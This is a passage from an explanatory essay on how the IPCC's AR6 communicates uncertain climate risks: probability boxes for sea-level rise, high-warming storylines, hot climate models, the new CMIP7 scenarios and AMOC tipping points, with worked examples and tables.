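Adding C raises the top of the span from 1.03 to 1.86 m without changing the bottom. The old span of 0.17 to 1.03 m is likely under A and B but not under C, which puts only about 42% of its probability there. Adding ten more groups that agreed exactly with A would not change the box. An equal mixture of A, B and C would put the chance of more than 1 m at about 27%, but the box does not include that figure because it does not weight the distributions.

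Adding a distribution can widen the box or leave it unchanged, but never narrow it. Choosing which distributions to admit therefore matters more than any later calculation, because one badly founded distribution could widen the box by any amount. AR6 protected the main result by drawing a medium-confidence box that contained only the two comparison projects and a separate low-confidence box that contained all four sets of estimates.

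### What the two tiers say about 2100

Under very high emissions, the medium-confidence projections give a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 m by 2100. The low-confidence projections range from 0.6 m, the lowest 17th-percentile estimate, to about 1.6 m, the highest 83rd-percentile estimate. Using the 5th and 95th percentiles instead widens that range to 0.5 to 2.3 m.

The two tiers are much closer together under low emissions. The likely range is 0.32 to 0.62 m, and the 83rd percentile is 0.48 m with the ice-cliff model and 0.80 m with expert judgement. AR6 has no low-confidence range for scenarios between low and very high emissions, because too few studies had covered them. Kopp and colleagues call this a notable limitation, since current policies lead to emissions well below the very high scenario but significantly above the low one.

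The likely range includes only processes that AR6 assessed with at least medium confidence, so it depends on an assumption about the ice as well as on an emissions scenario. If ice cliffs do collapse, or if some other poorly understood process matters, the chance of a rise above 1.01 m could be greater than the roughly 17% that the range seems to imply. AR6 gave no "very likely" range because such a range would have had to account for the processes it could not quantify.

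The top of the second tier in 2100, a total rise of 1.6 m, comes from expert judgement. The ice-cliff model's 83rd percentile for the total is lower, at 1.2 m. For Antarctica alone, their 83rd percentiles are nearly equal, at 0.53 m from the model and 0.56 m from the experts. The experts allow for much more sea-level rise from Greenland, with an 83rd percentile of 0.59 m, compared with 0.18 m in the medium-confidence estimates. By 2150 the ice-cliff model sets the top of the tier at 4.8 m, far above the experts' 2.9 m.

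In the Summary for Policymakers, the second tier appears as a single line above the solid curves and shaded ranges for the emissions scenarios, dashed to signal lower confidence. The line follows the highest 83rd percentile of the low-confidence box under very high emissions. It is labelled a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" that includes ice-sheet instability, and the text says that a rise above the likely range "cannot be ruled out". The chapter specifies that early break-up of the ice shelves, the two instabilities and faster ice loss from Greenland could together add more than a metre by 2100 under high emissions.

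The dashed line keeps the caveat from being lost, since anyone who copies the figure also copies the warning. The label is less successful, because it includes only "low-likelihood", while Kopp and colleagues explain that "not well known" is the part of AR6's definition that applies to the ice. Under the experts' distribution, sea level has a 17% chance of ending up above the line in 2100 if emissions are very high, which is too probable to count as "very unlikely" in the IPCC's vocabulary.

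### A storyline with a place to watch

The label refers readers to Box 9.4 of the sea-level chapter, which gives a storyline, an account of how the high rise could happen without assigning it a probability. In this storyline, strong warming breaks up the Antarctic ice shelves sooner than models project. Both instabilities then begin abruptly over wide areas, while Greenland loses ice faster through surface melting and the flow of its glaciers into the sea.

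If one of these events goes badly, others are more likely to as well, because they all depend strongly on global temperature and on the extra warming near the poles. Box 9.4 therefore allows for two routes to a very high sea-level rise. One or two Antarctic processes could reach the top of their plausible range, or several processes in both hemispheres could each make a moderate contribution.

The IPCC also points out that the main uncertainty is about the timing. It has high confidence that the sea will eventually rise by more than 1.01 m in any future warming scenario, though this could take centuries or millennia. A coastal engineer can use that finding without any probability, since a defence that can be raised later will almost certainly be needed at some point.

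In Box 9.4, the IPCC considers Thwaites Glacier, on the Amundsen Sea, the ideal site to monitor for the first warning signs, which it thinks could possibly appear within the next few decades. The glacier is melting faster in some spots and more slowly in others than models simulate. Tides and channels of warm water affect the melting, and surface meltwater could break up the glacier's floating shelf much earlier than expected. The glacier is also retreating towards deeper bedrock and would reach it in about 30 years at its present rate.

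Monitoring the processes that drive ice-sheet collapse is better than monitoring sea level alone. In the simulations behind *Evolving understanding of Antarctic ice-sheet physics and ambiguity in probabilistic sea-level projections*, Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by 2050 had almost no correlation with its contribution by 2100 and later. A slow rise over the next 25 years would therefore be weak evidence against the worst outcomes, and anyone relying on tide gauges would learn of them late. But Box 9.4 does not say how fast Thwaites would have to retreat, or how much of its ice shelf would have to disappear, before planners should abandon the likely range. Without a threshold fixed in advance, people can argue about every new measurement.

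### One distribution instead of two tiers

Grandey, a climate scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and his co-authors think AR6 should have gone further, because planners with little tolerance for uncertainty need a high-end figure with a probability attached, and AR6 does not provide one. In *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* (Grandey, Dauwels et al., 2024), they merged AR6's four sets of projections into a single distribution.

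They assumed that the medium-confidence projections are the best guide to the middle of the distribution and that the low-confidence box is the best guide to its ends. At each percentile p, they took a weighted average of two sea levels:

F(p) = w(p) × M(p) + (1 − w(p)) × B(p).

M is the average of the two medium-confidence projections. B is the highest value in the low-confidence box at percentiles above the median, and the lowest value at percentiles below it. The weight w is 1 between the 17th and 83rd percentiles, so only M counts there. Outside that range, w falls linearly to 0 at the 0th and 100th percentiles. At the 95th percentile, the weight on M is 0.05 ÷ 0.17, or about 29%, and the weight on B is about 71%.

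Under very high emissions, the merged distribution has a median sea-level rise of 0.8 m by 2100 and a very likely range of 0.5 to 1.9 m. Under low emissions, the very likely range is 0.3 to 1.0 m. The chance of a rise above 1 m is 16% under very high emissions. For a yes-or-no question such as whether the rise will exceed 1 m, a probability box reduces to a range of probabilities, which is 2 to 51% across the four original projections.

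The 16% figure depends heavily on the choice of weights. The ice-cliff model and the experts have no influence below the 83rd percentile, which M puts at 0.9 m, so the method fixes the chance of exceeding 0.9 m at 17%. The projection based on expert judgement has a median of 1.0 m, which puts the chance of exceeding that same 0.9 m above half. Grandey and colleagues chose their weights to stay close to AR6's likely range, and they mention a triangular weighting as a simpler option. If that weighting peaked at the median, it would raise the outer edge's weight at the 95th percentile from 71% to 90% and move the top of the very likely range from 1.9 m closer to 2.3 m.

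The merged distribution is still defensible. Grandey and colleagues present it as a best estimate that depends on their assumptions, and they publish those assumptions as equations that anyone can change. A published formula is better than leaving each engineer to choose weights in private. Cost-benefit analysis also needs a single distribution, so the box alone doesn't give many users the input they need. The 16% figure alone doesn't show that the underlying estimates differ by a factor of about 25, but Grandey and colleagues report that spread as well. The IPCC could do the same by keeping the box as its assessment and adding a merged distribution as one transparent way of weighting it.

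For some decisions, the choice of method makes little difference. In a plain-language account of the work, Horton and Grandey conclude that preparing for more than a metre of rise by 2100 is necessary, given that warming will probably exceed 2°C. Someone protecting a power station would reach the same conclusion from a range of 2 to 51%, but someone deciding whether a car park is worth protecting might not, and would find the single figure more useful.

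A third approach gives a high-end figure but no percentile. In *A high-end estimate of sea-level rise for practitioners*, van de Wal, Nicholls and colleagues started from a workshop of about 25 scientists and 10 practitioners and judged the physical evidence for each contribution to sea-level rise separately. For 2100, they estimated a rise of up to 0.9 m with 2°C of warming and up to 1.6 m under very high emissions. For 2300, the figures are 2.5 m and 10.4 m.

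"A High-End Estimate of Sea Level Rise for Practitioners" objects to attaching a percentile to every outcome when the Antarctic part may rest on a single study, because this implies more confidence than anyone has. It also objects to structured expert judgement, which hides the processes the experts had in mind. Its own estimates are easier to trace because each comes with a physical argument. It emphasises the timing of ice-shelf collapse more than the ice-sheet instabilities. Its estimate of 1.6 m of sea-level rise by 2100 matches the 83rd percentile of AR6's low-confidence projection. That agreement is mildly reassuring, though both drew on much of the same literature.

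### Evidence since AR6

*The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability* (Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues, August 2024) is the most direct test of ice-cliff collapse since AR6. Morlighem and colleagues note that all earlier projections that included such collapse had used one model and a simple rule for how fast cliffs break. They put a rule with a firmer physical basis into three ice-sheet models and simulated the glaciers of the Amundsen Sea coast. Their co-authors Crawford and Benn had earlier derived such a rule from detailed simulations of breaking cliffs.

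Thwaites did not retreat further this century in any of the three models. Morlighem and colleagues then forced the grounding line back into the deeper basin to expose a taller cliff, which should have been ideal for starting a runaway collapse. The ice sped up and thinned rapidly, which slowed the breaking and stabilized the cliff. They concluded that Thwaites may be less vulnerable than researchers had thought and that projections that include cliff collapse need to be re-evaluated.

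This is good evidence against rapid ice-cliff collapse, especially because the forced retreat created highly favorable conditions for the mechanism. But *Modeling study finds highest prediction of sea-level rise unlikely* (2024), Dartmouth College's announcement of the results, says Thwaites is still "likely to retreat unstably in the coming centuries". The simulations also covered only one stretch of coast and one century, while the ice-cliff model's largest effects come after 2100 and involve other parts of Antarctica.

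Evidence from the past has become more mixed. The ice-cliff simulations were based partly on the last interglacial, a warm period about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, when Antarctica may have lost a great deal of ice. *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial*, published in January 2025, reports that one of the continent's major ice shelves lasted through this period. The finding weakens the case for a general collapse of shelves at that level of warmth, but it is less informative about very high emissions, because AR6 estimates that the last interglacial was only 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than 1850–1900. The same paper illustrates how much of an outlier the ice-cliff model has become. Most models project that Antarctica will add a few tens of centimetres to sea level by 2200 even under very high emissions, while the ice-cliff model projects 5 m.

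*Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming* (February 2026) reviews evidence that Antarctica probably added several metres to sea level in past periods only about 1 to 3°C warmer than today. Large ice losses are therefore possible at temperatures the world may well reach. This evidence mainly concerns how much ice Antarctica can lose, whereas the second tier of projections for 2100 depends on how quickly it loses that ice.

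Taken together, the newer evidence lowers the upper tier of projections, but AR6's method would lower some figures and not others. If the IPCC dropped the ice-cliff model from the low-confidence projections, the 83rd percentile for 2150 under very high emissions would fall from 4.8 to 2.9 m. The 2100 figure would stay at 1.6 m, because it is set by expert judgement. The specialists whom Bamber and colleagues consulted may have had cliff collapse in mind, and if so they might now give lower estimates. Nobody can correct for this, since the published numbers do not separate cliff collapse from the other processes. The IPCC would need a new round of expert judgement, with the reasons written down this time.

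## High-warming storylines: describing a possible world without giving its odds

AR6 gave planners a second set of numbers for ice sheets. For warming above the usual range, it mainly described what would have to be true for the climate to be that sensitive, and how each region would then change. This description is a storyline, like Box 9.4's account of rapid ice loss.

### What makes an account a storyline

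In *Storylines*, Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) define a storyline as a physically self-consistent sequence of past events or plausible future ones. They ask what drives the events and whether those drivers are plausible, without assigning the storyline a probability in advance.

Their main example is a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. A cold front brought heavy snow, and two days later a warm front with a narrow band of very moist air brought rain that fell on the fresh snow. Rain and meltwater flooded two valleys, and mudflows blocked roads and a tunnel. Forecasters missed the flood because their models do not capture a small circulation of air inside one valley. This circulation helped drop more than three times as much rain on one side of the valley as on the other.

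A researcher can turn this flood into a storyline about the future by assuming warmer air and working out the effects. Warmer air carries more moisture to the mountains. Rain on snow becomes less likely in autumn and more likely in winter. Frozen winter ground would shed more of the water, but colder snow would take more heat to melt. Some of these effects worsen the flood and others lessen it, and a specialist can check each one without knowing how likely the flood is.

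An emissions scenario describes what people might do, whereas a physical storyline takes emissions as given and describes how the climate might respond. Confusingly, the IPCC also uses "storyline" for the social and economic narratives behind its scenarios. A storyline also differs from a forecast, which can be scored against what happens. A storyline about the Swiss flood could still be sound if the flood never recurred. To refute it, a critic would have to show that its physics is wrong or that its parts contradict each other.

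The parts of a storyline must fit together. A map of the worst result everywhere is therefore not a storyline, because it describes no possible atmosphere. For example, the IPCC published maps that show, for every point on the globe, nearly the largest increase and nearly the largest decrease in rainfall that any model produced there. It warned readers not to interpret these maps as patterns, because neighbouring points come from different simulations.

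### What would have to be true

AR6's high-warming storylines depend mostly on climate sensitivity being close to 5°C, the top of the very likely range, or above it. Physics alone has trouble excluding such values, for a reason that is mostly arithmetic. Sensitivity is a ratio,

S = F ÷ λ,

where F is the extra heat that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps and λ is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree it warms. The IPCC estimates F at 3.93 watts per square metre and λ at 1.16 watts per square metre per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The central values give a sensitivity of 3.4°C. If λ is one standard deviation higher, sensitivity falls to 2.5°C, but if λ is one standard deviation lower, sensitivity rises to 5.2°C. Errors of the same size therefore add 1.8°C in one direction and take off only 0.9°C in the other. From an understanding of the individual processes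 alone, the IPCC's very likely range was 2.1 to 7.7°C.

AR6 reached its narrower range of 2 to 5°C by adding other evidence, mainly the warming observed since the 19th century and reconstructions of past climates. For sensitivity to exceed 5°C, much of that evidence would have to be misleading, and the IPCC lists ways this could happen.

For a high-warming storyline to hold, the observed warming would have to be misleading in at least one of two ways. First, aerosols, fine particles that come largely from pollution and reflect sunlight, may have hidden more greenhouse warming than scientists think. If so, the warming so far is a response to a weaker net push, and the climate must be more sensitive than it looks.

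The second involves the pattern of ocean surface warming. The eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed relatively little since 1870, and both have cooled since 1980. Low cloud has increased over the eastern Pacific and reflected more sunlight. If those waters warm strongly later, the planet will shed heat less easily than it does now. The IPCC has high confidence that this change will come eventually but low confidence that it will come this century. It estimates that the change would lower λ by 0 to 1.0, with low confidence in the upper end. If the historical record taken at face value implied a λ of 1.6, and so a sensitivity of 2.5°C, lowering λ by 0.5 would raise the sensitivity to 3.6°C and lowering it by 1.0 would raise it to 6.6°C.

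Clouds would also have to amplify warming strongly, and temperature reconstructions of past climates would have to be substantially biased. The IPCC rates each condition on the list as unlikely or very unlikely but does not rule any of them out.

This list is more useful than a statement that high sensitivity "cannot be ruled out", because researchers can investigate each condition, and an answer on any of them would change how seriously people should take the storyline. For instance, Shepherd and colleagues suggest testing recent arguments that aerosols have cooled the planet only modestly. If those arguments hold up, one of the two ways of reconciling high sensitivity with the observed warming becomes much harder to believe.

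AR6 does put an upper bound on the probability of its high-warming storyline. The IPCC calls warming above the very likely range "extremely unlikely", an additional term on its scale that means 5% or less. The ice-sheet storyline has no such bound. However, AR6 assigns only medium confidence to the upper limit of climate sensitivity, so the bound is less certain than "extremely unlikely" suggests.

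### Mapping the hotter world

AR6 described two levels of high warming, one at the top of the very likely range and one above it. The table gives the IPCC's global averages for 2081–2100, relative to 1995–2014. Adding about 0.9°C converts them to the 1850–1900 baseline.

| | Low emissions | Very high emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.9°C | 3.5°C |
| Top of the very likely range | 1.5°C | 4.8°C |

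The assessment maps the world at the top of the range in two ways. The first scales up the average warming pattern across all the models until global warming reaches 4.8°C for very high emissions, or 1.5°C for low emissions. The second averages the five models whose warming comes closest to those figures. The two maps agree fairly well for very high emissions and less well for low emissions, where the five-model average shows a larger area of cooling in the North Atlantic. For warming above the range, the assessment averages the few models that warm that much.

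The IPCC reports that under very high emissions, the high-warming models show more than 6°C of warming over most land outside the tropics and over parts of the Amazon. The Arctic warms by more than 10°C, about 30% more than the best estimate. In the more severe version, warming exceeds 8°C over parts of the Amazon and 6°C over most other tropical land.

The results for low emissions may matter more to governments, because they describe what could happen if climate policy succeeds. Much of Eurasia and North America would warm by 2 to 3°C compared with recent decades, about 40% more than the best estimate, and the Arctic by more than 4°C. Cumulative emissions that would likely keep global warming below 2°C would instead lead to 2.5°C or more, so countries could meet their emissions targets and still miss their temperature target. Governments can prepare for that possibility without knowing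 whether its probability is 2% or 5%.

Rainfall is harder to map. At the top of the range under very high emissions, changes in annual rainfall are about 30 to 40% larger than in the best estimate. Many regions north of 50°N get over 30% more rain, while the Mediterranean loses more than 30%, depending on the season. But the models that warm most do not always show the largest changes in rainfall, partly because rainfall also depends on winds. Shepherd and colleagues cite work on winter storms in central Europe and winter drying around the Mediterranean, where the difference between the most extreme wind storylines had as much effect as several degrees of global warming. A farmer in southern Spain might therefore need a storyline about winds as much as one about global temperature. The IPCC acknowledges that its high-warming storylines do not cover the largest changes possible in a given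 region.

### Using models that run too hot

The models behind these maps include some that the IPCC considered too sensitive for AR6's main projections. *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a Carbon Brief article by climate scientists, reports that 18% of the latest generation of models have a sensitivity above 5°C. The most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested had trouble simulating the last ice age. For those main projections, the IPCC adjusted the model results to fit observations and its own assessment of sensitivity. This lowered the warming projected between 2015–2020 and 2100 by 15 to 29%, compared with a simple average of the models.

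Relying on the same models is more defensible for a storyline than for the main projections, because a storyline assumes the amount of warming. The model only has to estimate what that much warming would do to rain, ice and regional temperatures. The main projections have to estimate the warming itself, so a model that responds too strongly biases them directly. The IPCC notes that some of the hottest models represent several aspects of today's climate well.

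Even so, the hot models caused a dispute. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, argued that other researchers should follow AR6 in weighting models by how well they fit the evidence. Many were still giving every model equal weight, which overstated the likely effects of climate change. Carbon Brief's article, by the same team, suggests a simple filter based on the warming a model shows when carbon dioxide, rising by 1% a year, has doubled. Dropping models outside AR6's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2°C removes about 40% of the models and closely reproduces AR6's global projections.

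Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues objected in the same journal three months later, in *Climate impact assessments should not discount `hot' models* (2022). A later study, which the World Meteorological Organization reported in *Impact studies should include high-sensitivity climate models* (2024), argues for keeping these models in regional work because global warming is not always a good guide to regional change. Carbon Brief's article concedes much of this, giving the example of future drought in the North American southwest, which is highly uncertain but has little to do with how sensitive a model is.

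The dispute over hot models is mostly about which models belong in an average, and neither side objects to using hot ones for storylines. Carbon Brief's article recommends them for studying unlikely but severe outcomes, and puts the chance of a climate sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5%. Deep South Challenge's *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024), from a New Zealand research programme, also supports using them for "what if" questions.

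Both sides could also accept a method that AR6 used widely, which compares the effects that models project at a given level of global warming, such as 3°C, whatever year each model reaches it. This separates the question of what 3°C would do from whether and when the world will get there. The method works less well for effects that depend on how fast the warming came or where aerosols were at the time.

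A more serious problem is that AR6's maps may not match its list of conditions. In the list, high sensitivity is compatible with the historical record because aerosols or ocean patterns hid some of the warming. The hottest models instead tend to overestimate past warming, so observations already count against the way they reach a very hot world. This mismatch probably does little harm to broad results, such as the Arctic warming much more than the tropics, because they appear at every level of warming. It is a better reason to distrust the rainfall maps, and it makes the storyline less self-consistent than the definition requires. Researchers could address this by using only hot models that reproduce the historical record, if there are enough of them.

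### A lower top scenario

AR6's most dramatic maps assume the very high emissions of its top scenario. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven new scenarios for the next generation of climate models, which will inform AR7. They judge that emissions that high "have become implausible", given the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. Their new top scenario, called High, has emissions "as high as plausible" and assumes that governments roll back existing policies.

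Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that carbon dioxide emissions under the High scenario total about 3,800 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100, half the total under AR6's top scenario. He ran both scenarios through the same simple climate model. Warming in 2100, relative to 1850–1900, was about 4.7°C under the AR6 scenario and 3.3°C under High (5th-to-95th percentile range 2.6 to 4.4°C).

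AR6's best estimate of warming by the end of the century under very high emissions, 4.4°C, is now the 95th percentile under High. That much warming used to require only very high emissions, but it now requires both a retreat from climate policy and an unusually strong response from the climate. Uncertainty about the climate's response therefore accounts for more of the worst case than before, which makes high-sensitivity storylines more relevant. The 5.7°C world that AR6 mapped is now well outside the range for 2100, but it might come later. Under High, about 20% of Hausfather's simulations reach 5°C by 2150.

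These percentages reflect AR6's assessment of climate sensitivity and do not test it, because Hausfather's climate model is tuned to that assessment. The full climate models may also give a wider range, because most of their runs will calculate carbon dioxide levels from emissions instead of starting from fixed levels, as earlier runs did. Their results will therefore include uncertainty about how much carbon the land and oceans absorb.

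Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to assign probabilities to the scenarios because that requires subjective judgements that researchers do not widely share. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible" likelihood, and they expect people to consider the High scenario less likely than the middle scenarios. By dropping the old top scenario, they in effect judged its probability negligible.

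The change also showed how readily people mistake a scenario for a forecast. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, describes the reaction to the end of the old top scenario and its predecessor, RCP8.5. The US president posted that the United Nations' climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, but the scenario had never been a prediction. Hausfather estimates that real progress in cutting emissions explains about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between the old top scenario and the path that current policies imply. The rest exists because such high emissions were never particularly likely, which scientists could have made clearer.

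### Whether detail misleads

Readers can misinterpret storylines in a similar way. A detailed account of a disaster often seems more probable than a bare statement that the disaster might happen, because the details make it easier to imagine. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Each added detail is another condition that must hold, so it can never make the account more probable and usually makes it less so.

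AR6's conditions for high sensitivity show how fast the probability can fall as conditions are added. The percentages below are invented, but they fit ratings of "unlikely" or "very unlikely". In the "unrelated" column, the conditions are independent. In the "linked" columns, each condition becomes more likely if the ones above it hold.

| Condition | Chance on its own | All so far, if unrelated | Chance given those above | All so far, if linked |
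|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong aerosol cooling or a misleading ocean pattern | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Strong amplification by clouds | 20% | 6% | 40% | 12% |
| Biased evidence from past climates | 10% | 0.6% | 40% | 4.8% |

The probability of the whole account cannot exceed 10%, the chance of its least likely condition, and it is only 0.6% if the conditions are independent. A reader who finds each step believable might still think the whole account is fairly likely.

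The table also shows that a sceptic who multiplies the three separate chances will get an answer eight times too low if the conditions are linked, as they probably are. If clouds amplify warming strongly, past climates should have changed more than the reconstructions show, which makes it more likely that the reconstructions are biased. A sceptic would also be wrong to treat the probability of one storyline as the probability of its outcome. If a dozen mutually exclusive storylines led to the same disaster, each with a 0.6% chance, the disaster would have a chance of about 7%.

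The usual reply to the objection is that a storyline is for exploring consequences, not estimating odds. Shepherd and colleagues describe how water managers and researchers tested the Upper Colorado River's supply system against three simulated climates, with and without a legal arrangement for managing diversions. For the hotter and drier case, they added effects such as wildfire and dust on the snow. They could learn whether the arrangement would cope in each case without knowing how likely any of them was. This reply works for testing a plan but not for deciding whether to fund it, because money spent on one danger can't be spent on others, and the choice between them depends on how likely each one is.

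Shepherd and colleagues also defend vivid accounts, because people tend to act as though a disaster they have never experienced is less likely than it is, even when they have accurate figures, and a concrete account can correct this. Their evidence from New York is mixed. From 1995 onwards, official reports and later studies described how a hurricane could flood the city's subway, some of them by simulating specific storms. The city still opened a new station at South Ferry in 2009, at a cost of about $550 million, without substantial flood protection. Hurricane Sandy flooded the station, which did not reopen until 2017. But the same studies helped officials prepare in the days before the storm. The transit authority removed signal equipment from tunnels it expected to flood, and most of the subway was running again within about a week, instead of the month it might have taken.

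A vivid storyline helps readers who underestimate a danger but misleads those who overestimate it, and an author needs some idea of the probability to tell which readers are which. Even a rough estimate, such as AR6's "extremely unlikely", is useful for this reason. Presenting several storylines together also helps. *A framework for physically consistent storylines of UK future mean sea level rise* (Palmer, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) presents five, ranging from mild to extreme.

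Authors can also limit the damage by choosing details that follow from the storyline's conditions, since these don't make it less likely. If strong warming is certain to melt a region's snow, then strong warming with melted snow is as likely as strong warming alone. A storyline should therefore assume as little as possible and derive as much as possible from those assumptions. AR6's storyline does this fairly well, with a short list of conditions and pages of regional effects derived from climate models. This is harder for AI, where nothing like a climate model exists to derive the effects.

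## Tipping points: stating consequences and direction when the odds are unknown

AR6's summary makes three short statements about the possible shutdown of the Atlantic Ocean's main system of currents. They address whether an abrupt collapse will happen this century, what a collapse would do, and what makes such outcomes more probable. None gives a probability of collapse.

### How a current can tip

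The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far North Atlantic the water loses heat to the air, becomes denser, sinks and flows back south at depth. The heat it carries helps keep northwestern Europe mild.

The AMOC carries salt north from the tropics, and the salt makes the water denser, which helps it sink. If rain and meltwater freshen the northern surface, the water sinks less easily and the AMOC slows. It then carries less salt north, which leaves the surface fresher still. In 1961, the American oceanographer Henry Stommel used a simple model to propose that such a system could have two stable states, according to Keating's *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?*, an explainer for Carbon Brief.

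A stripped-down version of that model shows how the threshold arises. Let q be the strength of the flow, on a scale where temperature differences alone would produce a flow of 1. Let s be the amount by which fresh water in the north slows it, so that q = 1 − s. Fresh water arrives at a rate f, and the current carries it away at a rate q × s. When the two rates balance,

f = q(1 − q).

The right-hand side cannot exceed 0.25, which it reaches when q is 0.5. As f rises slowly to 0.25, the flow weakens from 1 to 0.5, and it would recover if f fell again. Just above 0.25, the current can no longer remove fresh water as fast as it arrives. The north freshens, the current slows and removes even less, and the decline continues even if f rises no further. The model ends up with a weak flow in the opposite direction.

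| Fresh water input (f) | Flow before a collapse | Flow after a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.89 | −0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | −0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 (threshold) | −0.21 |
| 0.30 | No stable flow | −0.24 |

When the input f is 0.20, the model has two stable flows, and its history determines which one occurs. Suppose f rises to 0.30 and the current collapses. The current stays weak even after f returns to 0.20, well below the threshold, and recovers only when f falls to zero.

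The real AMOC also depends on winds and on mixing that this model leaves out. Keating describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers added fresh water to the North Atlantic in eight detailed climate models. After an input of 0.3 sverdrups (a sverdrup is a million cubic metres per second), the AMOC recovered in half the models and stayed weak in the rest. But adding fresh water may be a poor imitation of global warming. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 61 experts held that June. The workshop's organisers recommend looking for tipping points by raising carbon dioxide in the models instead, partly because warmer air, which stops the ocean from losing heat, may be the more likely trigger. Participants thought it plausible that the AMOC has more than one stable state, but disagreed about whether realistic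 warming could push it from one to another.

The AMOC could also shut down without tipping. The *News Explainer* from climatetippingpoints.info (2026) points out that the AMOC weakens in step with warming in many models, and that this weakening can reach 80% in the more sensitive ones, which is a common definition of collapse. A shutdown of this kind would probably be easier to reverse, since the AMOC would not have crossed a threshold.

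### AR6's three statements

Allan and colleagues state that the AMOC is very likely to weaken this century under every emissions scenario, but express "medium confidence that there will not be an abrupt collapse before 2100".

This statement is weaker than it may seem. AR6 defines an abrupt change as one that takes a few decades or less, so a collapse that began in 2070 and finished in 2170 would be consistent with the statement, as would a gradual decline to almost nothing. The statement also has a confidence level but no likelihood.

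Readers interpreted the IPCC's statement in opposite ways. Keating's article reports that the IPCC considers a collapse before 2100 "unlikely", a likelihood term the statement does not contain. CSER, a research centre on catastrophic risk, stressed the day after publication that the IPCC had "only" medium confidence that the AMOC would not collapse.

An abrupt collapse before 2100 would prove the statement wrong, but too late to be useful. If, before then, models that included the missing processes and matched the observations regularly simulated a collapse within this century, the IPCC would have to lower its confidence or drop the statement.

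The second statement is conditional. If an abrupt collapse occurred, it would "very likely" cause abrupt shifts in regional weather and the water cycle, such as a southward move of the tropical rain belt, weaker monsoons in Africa and Asia, stronger monsoons in the Southern Hemisphere, and drying in Europe. The assessment puts P(shifts | collapse) at 90% or more but gives no value for P(collapse). This is possible because researchers can shut down the AMOC in a model and observe the effects, however improbable a real shutdown is. The statement could prove wrong if better models showed no such shifts.

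The passage gives the directions of change but not their sizes. It is also unclear how much of it "very likely" applies to. In another version of the passage in AR6, which Keating quotes, a collapse only "could result in" the monsoon changes and the drying. The summary's list also omits the cooling of northern Europe, which is probably the effect Europeans most need to know about.

In the third statement, Allan and colleagues say with high confidence that the probability of low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes increases with global warming. This applies to such outcomes as a group. For the AMOC, it means a collapse is more probable at 3°C than at 2°C, though both probabilities are unknown. A government can conclude that cutting emissions reduces the risk. But without knowing whether an extra degree raises the chance from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 40%, it cannot work out how much the reduction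 is worth.

A finding that extra warming left the risk unchanged or lowered it would count against this statement. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) come closest to such a finding in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*. They raised carbon dioxide in a climate model by 0.5 parts per million a year, so doubling the pre-industrial level of about 280 would take 560 years. The AMOC stayed stable up to 5.5°C of warming, but it collapsed at about 2°C when carbon dioxide rose faster. Dijkstra's explanation, quoted in Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat*, is that slow warming gives the whole ocean, including its deepest layers, time to adjust.

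So a world that warms quickly by 2°C could be in more danger than one that warms slowly by 5°C, though this result comes from a single model. The level of warming is therefore an incomplete guide to the risk. AR6's statement still works for comparing its emissions scenarios, because the ones that are hotter in 2100 also warm faster.

### The table of abrupt changes

AR6 applied a similar approach to 15 parts of the climate system. For each, the IPCC assessed whether it could change abruptly, whether the change would reverse if the cause did, and what to expect this century. The table lists seven, with the IPCC's confidence in brackets.

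| System | Could it change abruptly? | If the cause is reversed | This century |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMOC | Yes (medium) | Recovers within centuries (high) | Very likely decline; no collapse (medium) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet and shelves | Yes (high) | Irreversible for decades to millennia (high) | Likely ice loss; deep uncertainty above 3°C |
| Greenland ice sheet | No (high) | Irreversible for millennia (high) | Virtually certain ice loss |
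| Carbon in permafrost | Yes (high) | Irreversible for centuries (high) | Virtually certain loss of frozen carbon |
| Tropical forest | Yes (low) | Irreversible for many decades (medium) | More carbon stored, depending on human disturbance (medium) |
| Boreal forest | Yes (low) | Irreversible for many decades (medium) | Dieback in the south, spread in the north (medium) |
| Global monsoon | Yes, if the AMOC collapses (medium) | Recovers within years to decades (medium) | Increase in monsoon rain (medium) |

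Greenland's row shows why the IPCC rated abruptness and reversibility separately. The ice sheet will melt too slowly to count as abrupt, yet the loss would last for millennia. The AMOC could collapse within decades and then recover, but the recovery could take centuries, which would make the collapse practically irreversible for anyone making plans today.

A "yes" in the table means only that an abrupt change is possible, so West Antarctica can have a "yes (high)" even if the chance of an abrupt change there is small. Armstrong McKay (2022) notes that the table does not explicitly give the temperatures at which these systems would tip, which makes it hard to use for setting a climate target.

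The monsoon's rating depends on the AMOC, and this is one of many such links. According to the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, the AMOC features in nearly half of the interactions between tipping points that researchers have assessed, though a few of these may be stabilising. A list that rates each system separately leaves out some of the risk because it omits these interactions.

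### Studies that find collapse nearer

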